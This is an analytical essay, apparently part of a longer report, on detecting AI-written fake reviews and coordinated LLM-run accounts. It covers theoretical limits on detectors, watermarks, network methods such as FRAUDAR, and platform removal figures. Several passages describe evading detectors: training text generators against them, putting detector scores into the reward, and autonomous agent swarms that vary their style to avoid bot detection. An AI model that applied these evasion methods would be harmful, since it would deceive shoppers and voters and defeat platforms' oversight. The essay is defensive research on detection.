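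The detection rate can therefore never exceed the false positive rate plus TV. At a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine-written texts. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.68, and guessing scores 0.5. Real detectors can score below the limit, and even the best possible detector in the kettle example reaches only 0.60. Catching 90% of machine text with a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Schnell explains that a better algorithm cannot remove this limit, because the human and machine texts themselves overlap.

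The theorem does not give the value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve, and found that text from larger GPT-2 models was closer to human web text. But to make the estimate feasible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which hides most of the differences a detector could use.

Working detectors provide better evidence, because TV is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. On Jabarian and Imas's Amazon reviews, Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were each about 0.5% or lower. This implies a TV of around 0.99, or somewhat less given the small sample and favourable threshold. The theorem allows nearly perfect detection at that distance, so it becomes a problem for platforms only if writers can move their text much closer to human writing.

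### Many reviews from one source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge, such as the many posts of a social media account that is either all human or all machine-written. If the posts are independent, small differences accumulate, and the TV between whole collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of posts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

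Of 100 reviews of the kettle, about 50 will be flat if customers wrote them and about 70 if the base model did. A rule that flags any group of 100 with more than 60 flat reviews misclassifies about 2% of each kind of group, even though a single review is very weak evidence of who wrote it.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and encyclopaedia passages. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it two passages from the same source instead of one. If scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 to only about 0.81, so some of the improvement may come from how the researchers built the pairs.

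The bigger difficulty for review sites is knowing which reviews share a source. A site can group hundreds of posts from one account, but a broker can post each review through a different buyer. Judging all of a product's reviews together doesn't help much, because the genuine ones dilute the signal. If machines wrote a tenth of a kettle's reviews, a distance of 0.20 between machine and human reviews shrinks to 0.02 between the mixture and purely human reviews. Detection then needs about a hundred times as many reviews, which means thousands. Pooling reviews therefore works only as well as the platform's means of grouping them, which usually depend on accounts and timing.

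Writing style might help group reviews. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six language models wrote reviews imitating human authors, and each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster. Four of the clusters were clearly further from the human reviews than the other two. But a cluster only identifies the model that wrote the reviews, not the broker who used it, and honest customers use the same models.

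The reply also assumes that the detector has an accurate model of human writing. Schnell argues that human prose has no single distribution, because it varies with genre, age, education and native language. If the buyers of a very cheap kettle wrote flat reviews 65% of the time, the rule above would wrongly flag about 83% of groups of 100 genuine reviews. Larger groups would make this error more likely, because extra samples amplify errors in a platform's model of its customers as well as real differences between customers and machines.

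Reviews are not fully independent. Buyers of the same kettle complain about the same lid, so each new review adds less information. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent texts and found that detection is still possible but requires more texts.

### Distance from the base model

Reward optimisation usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty does not measure distance from human writing, so we cannot infer from the amount of optimisation alone whether a model's text will be easy or hard to detect.

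In the kettle models, the KL divergence from the base model rises from 0 to 0.25 nats (β = 1) and then to about 1.1 (β = 0.5) as optimisation for sentiment gets stronger. The total variation (TV) distance from customers' reviews falls from 0.20 to 0.11, then rises to 0.42. The base model wrote more flat reviews than customers do, so adding a little praise brought its reviews closer to theirs. Stronger optimisation then produced far more gushing reviews than customers write.

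A small KL divergence from the base model limits how much a model's distance from human writing can change. The total variation (TV) distance between two models is at most the square root of half their KL divergence, which is 0.35 at 0.25 nats. If the base model's TV distance from human text is 0.99, a model that has moved 0.25 nats from the base model is still at least 0.64 away from human text.

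Training for people's approval often moves text away from human writing. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human or simulated preferences, with a KL penalty. Its answers improved in quality but became longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. In at least 18 of 22 comparisons, this training widened the gap in predictability between human and machine text. Two model families were exceptions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a Llama model without instruction training came closest to the range of human styles. In another model, instruction training shifted fiction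 much more than informational writing.

Training can also make a model's text more like human writing if that is the goal. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), fine-tuning ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works cut the share of its texts that detectors flagged from 97% to 3%. Readers also preferred the results to passages by expert human writers. Product reviews differ from literary prose, and no single reviewer writes as much as these authors did, but a review site publishes millions of genuine reviews that could serve as training data.

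### Tests on imitated and reworded text

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Three leading language models wrote one set from plain prompts and another set that imitated particular authors. The human passages predated ChatGPT and came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI missed | Imitations missed | Blogs | Fiction | Science |
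|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | 0% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The last three columns break down the missed imitations by genre. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. Blog posts are probably the closest of the three genres to reviews, and Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly all of the blog imitations. But the passages were more than fifteen times as long as the average Amazon review in Meng and colleagues' sample.

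Training a writer against detectors makes its text much harder to detect. In *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026), four open detectors caught an average of 2.4% of the resulting machine text at a false positive rate of 1%, and two of the four had not been used in training. A low detection rate does not prove that the text is close to human writing, because detectors can miss differences that remain.

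Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, built a detector that reduces a document to an outline and classifies it by its ideas instead of its wording. For comparison, they trained ProseLens on the full text of the same documents. When machine text was rewritten to seem human or altered in other ways, detection fell by an average of 4.9 percentage points for Pangram 4, 6.4 for IdeaLens and 10.6 for ProseLens. These losses are moderate, and far smaller than those of the open detectors.

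Rewriting with a language model affects honest writers more than dishonest ones. Across ten benchmarks in which a language model had polished, paraphrased or rewritten human text, Pangram 4 flagged 52% of documents and IdeaLens flagged 5.6%. Pangram's flags were often correct in that a machine had changed the words, but a platform that deleted everything Pangram flagged would delete many sincere reviews.

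IdeaLens could suit reviews in one respect, because it tends to treat details as human if they matter to the writer's point, such as a camera hatch that a tripod blocks, and as machine-made if they could describe any similar product. A kettle's stiff lid is the first kind of detail. However, Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on documents of at least 500 words and report that it is weaker on short texts, and a 30-word review barely has an outline.

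Most robustness tests alter only the machine text, which can hide false alarms. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied the same alterations to human text and tested nine open detectors on two collections. In 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration, the detector appeared to get better at separating machine text from human text when only the machine text was altered. None of these gains remained statistically significant when the human text was altered in the same way. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of human documents, some detectors flagged nearly all the altered human documents. No alteration in the larger set harmed every detector, and for eight of the nine detectors, the choice of language model mattered more than any alteration.

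Premise 3 is therefore well supported for open detectors when the writer trains against them. Commercial detectors lose some accuracy to imitation and rewriting but still catch most of the text in these tests. None of the tests ran reward-optimised reviews of ordinary length through a current commercial detector, which is the most important case for the premise.

### Retraining, secrecy and query limits

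A platform can retrain its detector on the text that got past it. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on few examples against an adversary and caught an average of about 81% of machine text at a false positive rate of 1%. Retraining works less well on unfamiliar text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports that several classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on the kind of text they had trained on, but all did worse on a new kind, and none remained reliable across both new models and new subjects.

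*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to produce two new versions of a text, one that keeps its content and one that keeps its style, and scores them together with the original. Without training a new neural network, this method improved AUROC by 22.3% over a strong existing detector on machine text rewritten to seem human.

Hardening a detector against paraphrasing can make it wrongly flag short human-written reviews. RADAR, one of the nine detectors Shill and Nandi tested, was trained in competition with a paraphrasing program. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human documents, it flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

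Platforms' one lasting advantage is that a posted review stays the same while the detector improves. To stay up, the review has to get past next year's detector as well as this year's. But by then it may already have had most of its effect, as in He and colleagues' Amazon study.

Keeping a detector secret makes it harder to train against, but secrecy alone is weak protection because the writer in StealthRL also evaded detectors it had not trained against. Limiting queries should help more. A company that sells access to a detector can cap how many texts each customer submits and look for customers who submit many variants of the same text. If a platform never reveals its detector's scores, a seller can learn only from which posts disappear.

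Learning that way is expensive where reviews require purchases. Ziegler and colleagues' style experiment used 5,000 comparisons. If learning what a platform removes took that many posts, the invented café would spend about $5,000 and the kettle seller about $130,000, before counting what the surviving posts earned. The lessons would also be unreliable, because a platform may have removed a post for its account history rather than its wording. Delaying removals would make the feedback even harder to interpret, but would leave fakes in front of shoppers for longer. None of the tests above measured how well query limits or delays work.

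### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model's developer adds to its output. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the model favours green ones. Anyone with the rule can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens. Watermarking increases the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, so the upper limit on a detector's AUROC can be close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test in which such a watermark identified 99.8% of machine text at a false positive rate of 1%.

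Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts such as reviews. Suppose half of the tokens in human text are green by chance, and a watermark raises the share to 75%. In a 40-token review (about 30 words), a detector that requires at least 28 green tokens would wrongly flag about 0.8% of human reviews and catch about 82% of watermarked ones. At 200 tokens, it could catch practically all watermarked reviews at a similar false positive rate. It is also harder to favour green tokens when only a few wordings make sense.

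Watermarks' main weakness is that they need the cooperation of every major developer, because a seller can switch to a model without one. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a watermark strong enough to survive rewording risks more false alarms on human text, while a weaker one lets more machine text through. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a person can write text that a detector mistakes for watermarked output. Somebody could use this to discredit honest praise of a competitor on a review site.

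A developer could instead store everything its model writes and let platforms search the records for close matches. This wouldn't require a hidden pattern in the text, but Sadasivan and colleagues warn that keeping users' conversations could cause serious privacy problems. Both methods can detect only text written by the developer's own models.

### Does persuasive text attract more attention?

Optimising text for persuasion would partly defeat itself if the features that persuade readers also make text easier to detect. Xu and Zubiaga's results suggest this, because people's preferences led to longer and more repetitive text. In the political experiments, much of the AI's persuasive power came from supplying more information, which also takes more words, and longer texts are easier to classify.

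*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) studied about 65,000 machine-written persuasive texts in six languages. Software detected the persuasion more easily when a model had intensified it and less easily when the model had made it subtle. The study tested detection of persuasion rather than machine authorship, but a platform might use both signals. The results also suggest that the conflict is weaker for a writer who persuades subtly, as the writer of a believable review probably should.

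The fine-tuned literary prose is the best evidence against a conflict between appealing to readers and evading detectors, since readers preferred it and detectors rarely flagged it. But readers can prefer a passage of fiction without being persuaded by it. To persuade anyone, a review must also seem to come from a customer, so some changes that make it more convincing may also make it harder to detect.

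In the kettle example, detection depends on whether a platform sees one review or many. Rewarding persuasion directly at β = 0.5 made the model write the measured review 93% of the time, compared with 40% for customers. The TV between its reviews and customers' reviews rose from 0.20 for the base model to 0.53. A single measured review is not suspicious, because customers often write them. A platform can notice that the model writes them unusually often only if it knows which reviews come from the same source.

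An operator could include a detector's score in the reward. Having to evade the detector cannot increase the maximum persuasiveness of the reviews, but it might reduce it only slightly. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off on fake reviews. Measuring it would require reviews from the same model before and after optimisation, real readers to judge them, and a current detector with a fixed false positive rate.

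## Detection from accounts, timing and networks

A platform works out which reviews share a source mostly from its records of accounts, devices, purchases and posting times. Premise 4 of the flood argument is that behavioural detectors, which use these records, also fail.

### Signals from accounts and groups

A sudden burst of reviews is the simplest warning sign, but it produces many false alarms. If a product averages one review a day and customers post independently, the chance of eight or more in a day is about 1 in 100,000. A site with a million such products would therefore see about ten of these bursts every day by chance. Discounts, holidays and television coverage would cause many more.

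Detectors can also compare an account's ratings with those of other buyers. An account looks suspicious if it gives five stars to ten products that other buyers rate three on average, though its owner may be easily pleased. If most of a product's reviews are fake, the comparison makes honest customers look suspicious instead, because they disagree with the majority.

Account history exposes new accounts that post only praise. It works less well on refunded buyers, since sellers look for people with established accounts. The survey *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes a system whose developers found that review manipulators behaved much like regular users, but their connections to other users were more revealing. Fake reviewers also tend to review the same set of products within a short period. Ten strangers may all buy the same kettle, but they are unlikely to also buy the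 same lamp, phone case and yoga mat in the same fortnight.

Devices, internet addresses and payment cards can also link accounts. Couples share tablets and students share a university network, so a single link proves little. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese retailer JD.com combines many links. Starting from one review, its system finds similar reviews, adds the accounts, devices and internet addresses behind them, and collects other reviews from the same sources. A language model then judges the evidence. In tests on JD.com reviews, the system found 90.1% of the fakes, compared with 83.0% for the company's previous system, and 98.8% of its flags were right, compared with 95.3%. Removing the accounts, devices and other links from the evidence hurt performance more than removing the similar reviews.

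Lu and colleagues do not explain how they determined which reviews were fake. If the labels came from JD.com's investigations, fakes the company never noticed would not count as misses.

### A dense block in a small graph

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, turned the search for groups into an algorithm. It treats a site as a graph in which a line joins each reviewer to every product they reviewed, and looks for a set of reviewers and products with unusually many lines between them. The simplest version gives each set a score:

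score = reviews inside the set / (reviewers + products in the set)

Suppose four hired reviewers each review the same three cheap kettles, and eight ordinary customers review a popular kettle. Four of the customers also review a toaster, and three others each review one of the cheap kettles.

| Set | Reviewers | Products | Reviews inside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired reviewers and cheap kettles | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1.71 |
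| Ordinary customers, popular kettle and toaster | 8 | 2 | 12 | 1.20 |
| Whole graph | 12 | 5 | 27 | 1.59 |

The first two sets contain equally many reviews, but the hired reviewers' set packs them into fewer accounts and products.

Checking every possible set would take far too long on a real site. FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the reviewer or product with the fewest remaining reviews, then reports the highest-scoring set it found along the way. Here, it first removes the customer who reviewed only the popular kettle, which raises the score to 1.63. It then removes the other customers, the popular kettle and the toaster, leaving the hired reviewers and cheap kettles with a score of 1.71. Removing a hired reviewer would lower the score to 1.50, so the algorithm correctly reports these seven reviewers and kettles. Hooi and colleagues proved that this method always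 finds a set with at least half the highest possible score.

Hired reviewers can try to look normal by also reviewing honest products, which Hooi and colleagues call camouflage. In the example, this leaves the block's score at 1.71, because the block still has 12 reviews and seven members. No amount of camouflage can lower a fraudulent block's score. This guarantee also holds for the version Hooi and colleagues recommend, in which reviews of popular products count for less. It would fail if reviews by very active accounts counted for less, because camouflage would then reduce the weight of the fake reviews.

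This guarantee does not prevent the algorithm from flagging honest products. If all four hired reviewers also review the popular kettle, adding it to the block raises the score to 16/8 = 2.0, so the algorithm flags it too. The recommended version reduces this risk by weighting each review by 1/log(d + 5), where d is the product's number of reviews. It still flags the kettle in this tiny graph, but if the kettle had 5,000 reviews, adding it would lower the block's score.

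The guarantee also doesn't cover fraud that is spread thinly. Hooi and colleagues calculated how much could escape on several real sites. In their Tripadvisor data, 50 fraudulent accounts reviewing 100 hotels would have to post fewer than 100 reviews in total, an average of less than one per hotel, to avoid guaranteed detection. This assumes that at least half of each hotel's reviews are fake. If only 5% were fake, roughly the share for the café that needs two fakes among 40 reviews to gain half a star, the limit would be about 50% higher.

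The number of accounts matters more. If a broker sells 2,000 reviews of 100 products and posts them from 50 accounts, the block scores 13.3. Using 2,000 accounts that each post once lowers the score below 1 and means no two products share a reviewer, but it requires 40 times as many accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to less concentrated fraud.

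A dense block can also form without fraud. For example, the residents of a small town may all review the same six restaurants. Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on 1.47 billion Twitter follows and found about 4,000 accounts that followed, on average, 68% of the accounts in a similarly sized group. When people checked a sample of these followers without knowing which accounts the algorithm had flagged, 57% looked fraudulent or were no longer active, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users. The other 43% showed no clear sign of fraud.

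### Sellers who buy reviews on Amazon

The best test of network detection on real-world fake reviews uses the Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) compared about 1,500 of these sellers' products with 2,714 competing products that appeared alongside them in search results. The researchers linked two products if the same person had reviewed both, then measured how central each product was in the network and how closely its neighbours were linked to each other. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

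| Information used | AUROC | Buyers correctly flagged | Competitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

He and colleagues write that network features outperformed the others on every measure, but the text model wrongly flagged less than half as many competitors. It also missed far more buyers, so part of the difference reflects the threshold used for each model. The network model's AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is only 0.033 higher. The text model used the 1,000 most distinctive words in a product's reviews, and a modern language model might do better.

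The stronger argument for using networks is that they are hard to manipulate. A seller can easily reword a review, but sellers who buy reviews share a much smaller pool of reviewers than the millions of customers who review ordinary products. The 23 Facebook groups had about 368,000 memberships in total, and many people presumably belonged to several. By comparison, the study's data on Amazon's home and kitchen category alone contains 6.1 million reviewers.

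He and colleagues also ran a test in that category without known buyers. They sorted its 65,000 products into 20 clusters, and two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. However, they identified the suspected buyers with their own classifier, which was trained on the same kind of network data, so the test partly measures whether the method is consistent with itself.

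A platform could not safely ban every product that the network model flags. Known buyers of fake reviews made up about 36% of the study's sample, but if sellers had bought reviews for only 5% of a site's products, only about one in five flags would be right. Some flags counted as wrong in the study may have been correct, because nobody knows whether the competitors were innocent. He and colleagues also warn that bans would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals. They suggest lowering suspected products in search results instead, which removes the profit from fake reviews without putting an honest seller out of business.

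*Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) points out that the clusters also change as sellers launch and withdraw products every day. Even so, the approach still seems to work. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026), Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues recovered 92.2% of known recruited reviewers using only public data. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts their method found, 87 involved products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups.

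### Coordinated accounts run by language models

Refunded reviewers are real people, but a political campaign can run all its accounts with language models. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that each post and account in such a campaign may look ordinary, so the evidence is in how the accounts act together over time. Outside researchers rarely have the data to see this. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) argues that accounts run by language models adapt their language and behaviour, which makes existing bot detectors notably less accurate.

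Existing detectors easily caught at least one real network of accounts that used a language model. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to spread cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. A detector that looked for accounts sharing the same posts and one that looked for synchronised activity both had F1 scores of 0.99. On 32 political influence operations, they averaged 0.53 and 0.76 respectively. The scam accounts' text was fluent, but they still amplified each other's posts and kept similar schedules. The researchers' own detector, which measures how an account's behaviour changes over time, scored 0.94 on the scam network and averaged 0.88 on the political operations. These tests used equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, so on a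 platform where fakes are rare, a much larger share of flagged accounts would be genuine.

Language models can also produce the patterns that detectors look for without being told to. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary users. When the campaign agents learned who their teammates were, the share of their reposts that went to each other rose from 82% to 96%. Their posts were also much more alike than ordinary users' posts. But nobody asked the agents to hide, so the experiment shows only how they behave by default.

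In a harder test, *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added fictional campaigns written by a language model to real data from 195 Telegram channels. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting worked only on campaigns that had those features. A detector that compared the meaning of posts found every campaign in which each channel promoted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

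The detector mostly missed quieter campaigns. When each channel posted one vague message a day, it still ranked campaign channels above most genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. This is a serious weakness, although staying quiet also reduces the number of people a campaign reaches.

When the detector caught 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, it also wrongly flagged 16.6% of genuine channels. It wrongly flagged 27% of the genuine channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the eight Israeli ones. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because outlets that repeat the same sources resemble a campaign. A platform that used such a detector to remove accounts could silence some political communities much more than others.

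In a separate simulation, language models also ran the ordinary channels, and every detector failed. The simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. Real platforms are far less uniform, but detection may get harder as more people write with the same few models.

Timing can also mislead investigators. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) studies thousands of AI agents that wrote to a small German-language wiki. A natural first analysis gave strong statistical evidence of coordination (p ≈ 0.0005), but the paper identifies four pitfalls in drawing such conclusions from activity logs.

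### Why behaviour is harder to optimise than text

An operator can generate a thousand drafts of a review, score them in minutes and discard all but one. But testing which account behaviour avoids detection uses up accounts, purchases and time. An account with a two-year history takes two years to create, unless the operator buys or hijacks one. If a platform traces one fake review to an account, it can delete all the account's other reviews.

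Operators also get poor feedback. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a different way of running accounts would raise the survival rate from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 390 posts for each method. At the invented sellers' costs, the comparison would cost the kettle seller about $20,000 and the café about $800, before counting what the surviving posts earned. If removals take 100 days, as they did on average in the Amazon data, an operator running such comparisons one after another could complete only about three a year. Platforms also tend to remove linked accounts together, so 390 posts may provide much less information than 390 independent trials.

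This argument is strongest for marketplaces. The café can afford its test, and a broker could spread the cost across many clients. On social media, likes and replies arrive within minutes, so an operator can quickly learn which posts get attention. Learning what prompts an investigation takes longer, because a platform can watch a network for months before acting.

### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that autonomous agents could remove much of the protection these detection methods provide. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to reactions with little human oversight. Detectors usually look for accounts too similar to be independent, so agents that differ in style and rhythm and spend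 months taking part in a community would be harder to detect.

The reply works well for political platforms, where an account's history consists mostly of posts and conversations. People once had to write these, but language models can now produce them for almost nothing. On a marketplace, the history that matters consists of purchases, deliveries and payments. An agent can place an order, but someone still has to pay for the product. Agents also can't make an account age faster, although an operator who starts a thousand accounts today will have a thousand one-year-old accounts next year.

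Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection and do not test a swarm against a platform's detectors. They expect a continuing arms race in which detection makes manipulation harder but does not prevent it. They acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements often appear in sudden bursts, so a detector strict enough to stop a careful swarm might also stop real protesters.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. Behavioural detectors catch many fakes when reviews require purchases and brokers reuse accounts. They are much weaker against quiet political campaigns and businesses that need only a few reviews from unconnected accounts. None of these tests used the private data that large platforms hold on social media accounts, so the platforms' own detectors could be better than the published ones.

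### Purchase verification

A marketplace can accept reviews only from accounts that bought the product, or mark those reviews as verified. Either rule stops someone with a thousand accounts that have bought nothing from posting a thousand credible reviews.

Sellers can get around the verified-purchase rule by having reviewers make a real purchase and repaying them where the marketplace cannot see it. Applying their method to Amazon reviews up to 2023, Overgoor and colleagues estimate that about one in eight verified five-star reviews belong to groups with strong signs of coordinated recruitment, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. Verified reviews therefore seem more trustworthy, but the badge does not prove that a review is sincere. Some reviews in these groups may be genuine, because hired reviewers also buy things for themselves.

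Verification is even less reliable when reviewers supply the proof themselves. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ratings of AI agents on public blockchains. On one blockchain, it flagged 92.6% of ratings with a declared proof of payment as coming from networks of fake identities, the same share as for ratings with no evidence of a transaction.

A strict purchase rule would also exclude honest people, such as someone who received the kettle as a gift or a hotel guest whose partner made the booking. The café would have to match reviews to card payments or bookings, which would shut out customers who pay in cash. Linking reviews to purchases also creates a sensitive record for purchases such as a medical device or a divorce lawyer's services. Marking verified reviews without banning the rest avoids some of these problems but leaves unverified fakes on the page.

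### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood limits how many accounts one person can create. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes digital credentials that let users prove to a website that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer checks each person once, for example by scanning their iris, and the person can then use cryptography to prove to other sites that they were checked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one basic credential per person and compares this to existing checks based on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards.

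Such a credential cannot show that a review is true, since a real person can lie. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the limit on accounts holds only if people cannot sell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot generate them. How well the limit deters abuse therefore depends largely on the cost of renting a credential. The invented café breaks even at about $5 per account, so it could still profit if people rented out their credentials for $2. A political campaign could rent a thousand at $5 each for $5,000, which many campaigns could afford.

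Proof of personhood would help network detection. A broker who can no longer create accounts has to recruit more people or use the same ones repeatedly, and repeated use creates the dense blocks that FRAUDAR finds.

Identity verification can seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong. Millions of internet users lack identification, biometric checks create privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts, as Schroeder and colleagues note. Rules requiring real identities could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, with periodic checks to catch stolen accounts. This would hide posters' identities from other users, but posters would still have to trust whoever verified them.

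Honest reviewers are easier to deter than paid ones, because they gain almost nothing by posting. Suppose a site receives 900 honest reviews and 100 fakes. If an identity check deters half of the honest reviewers but only a quarter of the paid ones, 450 honest reviews and 75 fakes remain, raising the share of fakes from 10% to 14%.

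## What platform removals and exposed campaigns show

Several review platforms report every year or two how many reviews their own detectors and moderators have removed. These totals leave out the fake reviews that the platforms missed, which shoppers can still read.

### Five platforms' counts

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The removed reviews were 11% of the 70 million reviews it received. Automated systems made 91% of the removals, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026).

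Amazon's totals have become vaguer. Amazon (2024) said it had blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, and the company later reported more than 275 million for 2024. For 2025, Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives only "hundreds of millions".

Google's largest figure, from *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), is over 292 million reviews blocked or removed in 2025 for breaking any of its policies, including those unrelated to fakes. Google's *Featured protections* gives a count of 188 million for 2024 that covers only fake and manipulated reviews.

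| Platform | Year | What it counted | Number | Share of submissions | Before or after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 2025 | Fake reviews removed | 7.8 million | 11% | Not stated |
| Amazon | 2025 | Suspected fakes blocked | "Hundreds of millions" | Not stated | Before |
| Google Maps | 2025 | Reviews breaking any policy | Over 292 million | About 23% | Not separated |
| Google Maps | 2024 | Fake and manipulated reviews | 188 million | About 15% | Mostly before |
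| Tripadvisor | 2024 | Fraudulent reviews | 2.7 million | 8.7% | Not separated |
| Yelp | 2025 | Reviews removed by staff or through account closures | About 2.4 million | 11% | Not separated |

Google does not say how many reviews people submitted, so Google's removal shares in the table are estimates, calculated by dividing removed reviews by the total of published and removed reviews. For 2024, Google reports 999 million published reviews, and its *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* reports more than 240 million removals under all policies, the vast majority before anyone saw the review.

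Tripadvisor's figures show that its software doesn't catch every fraudulent review. The software rejected 7.3% of submissions, or about 2.3 million reviews. Even if all of those were fraudulent, at least 400,000 of the 2.7 million fraudulent reviews must have needed a human moderator or a user report to catch them. Tripadvisor reports every two years, so its figures are older than the others.

The matching 11% shares for Trustpilot and Yelp are a coincidence, because the two companies counted different things. Yelp removed 3% of about 21 million reviews in 2024 and 11% of about 22 million in 2025, so removals roughly quadrupled. Yelp also more than doubled its account closures to 1.3 million, mainly because of scammers posing as airline phone support. Closing an account deletes its reviews, so much of the increase in removals may have been unrelated to businesses buying positive reviews.

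Yelp also removed more than 80,000 reviews from the pages of businesses that had attracted sudden public attention, mostly through viral posts. When angry strangers review a restaurant they have never visited, their reviews are fake under the usual definitions, even though they are unpaid.

Yelp's software classed a further 17% of the site's 2025 reviews as "not recommended", moving them to a separate page and leaving them out of the star rating. Many of these are probably sincere. The classification depends partly on how reliable a reviewer seems, and *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) found that the software disproportionately hides reviews by less established users.

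### Why removals cannot show how common fakes are

Suppose a platform removes 100 fake reviews one year and 200 the next. It may have received twice as many fakes and caught the same share, or it may have received the same number and caught twice the share.

| | Fakes posted | Detection rate | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fakes, first year | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| More fakes, second year | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
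| Better detection, first year | 400 | 25% | 100 | 300 |
| Better detection, second year | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |

Readers see twice as many fakes as before if the platform received more of them, but a third fewer if its detection improved, and the removal count is the same in both cases.

Trustpilot's removals rose by 73% from 2024 to 2025. Better detection alone could explain the rise only if Trustpilot caught at most 58% of fakes in 2024, because it cannot have caught more than 100% in 2025. A combination of better detection, more fakes and more reviews overall seems more likely.

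The 2025 total is also weak evidence of how many fakes remain on the site. If Trustpilot caught 90% of fakes, about 900,000 stayed up, or 1.4% of its published reviews from that year. If it caught half, 7.8 million stayed up, or about one in eight. Both estimates assume that every removed review was fake.

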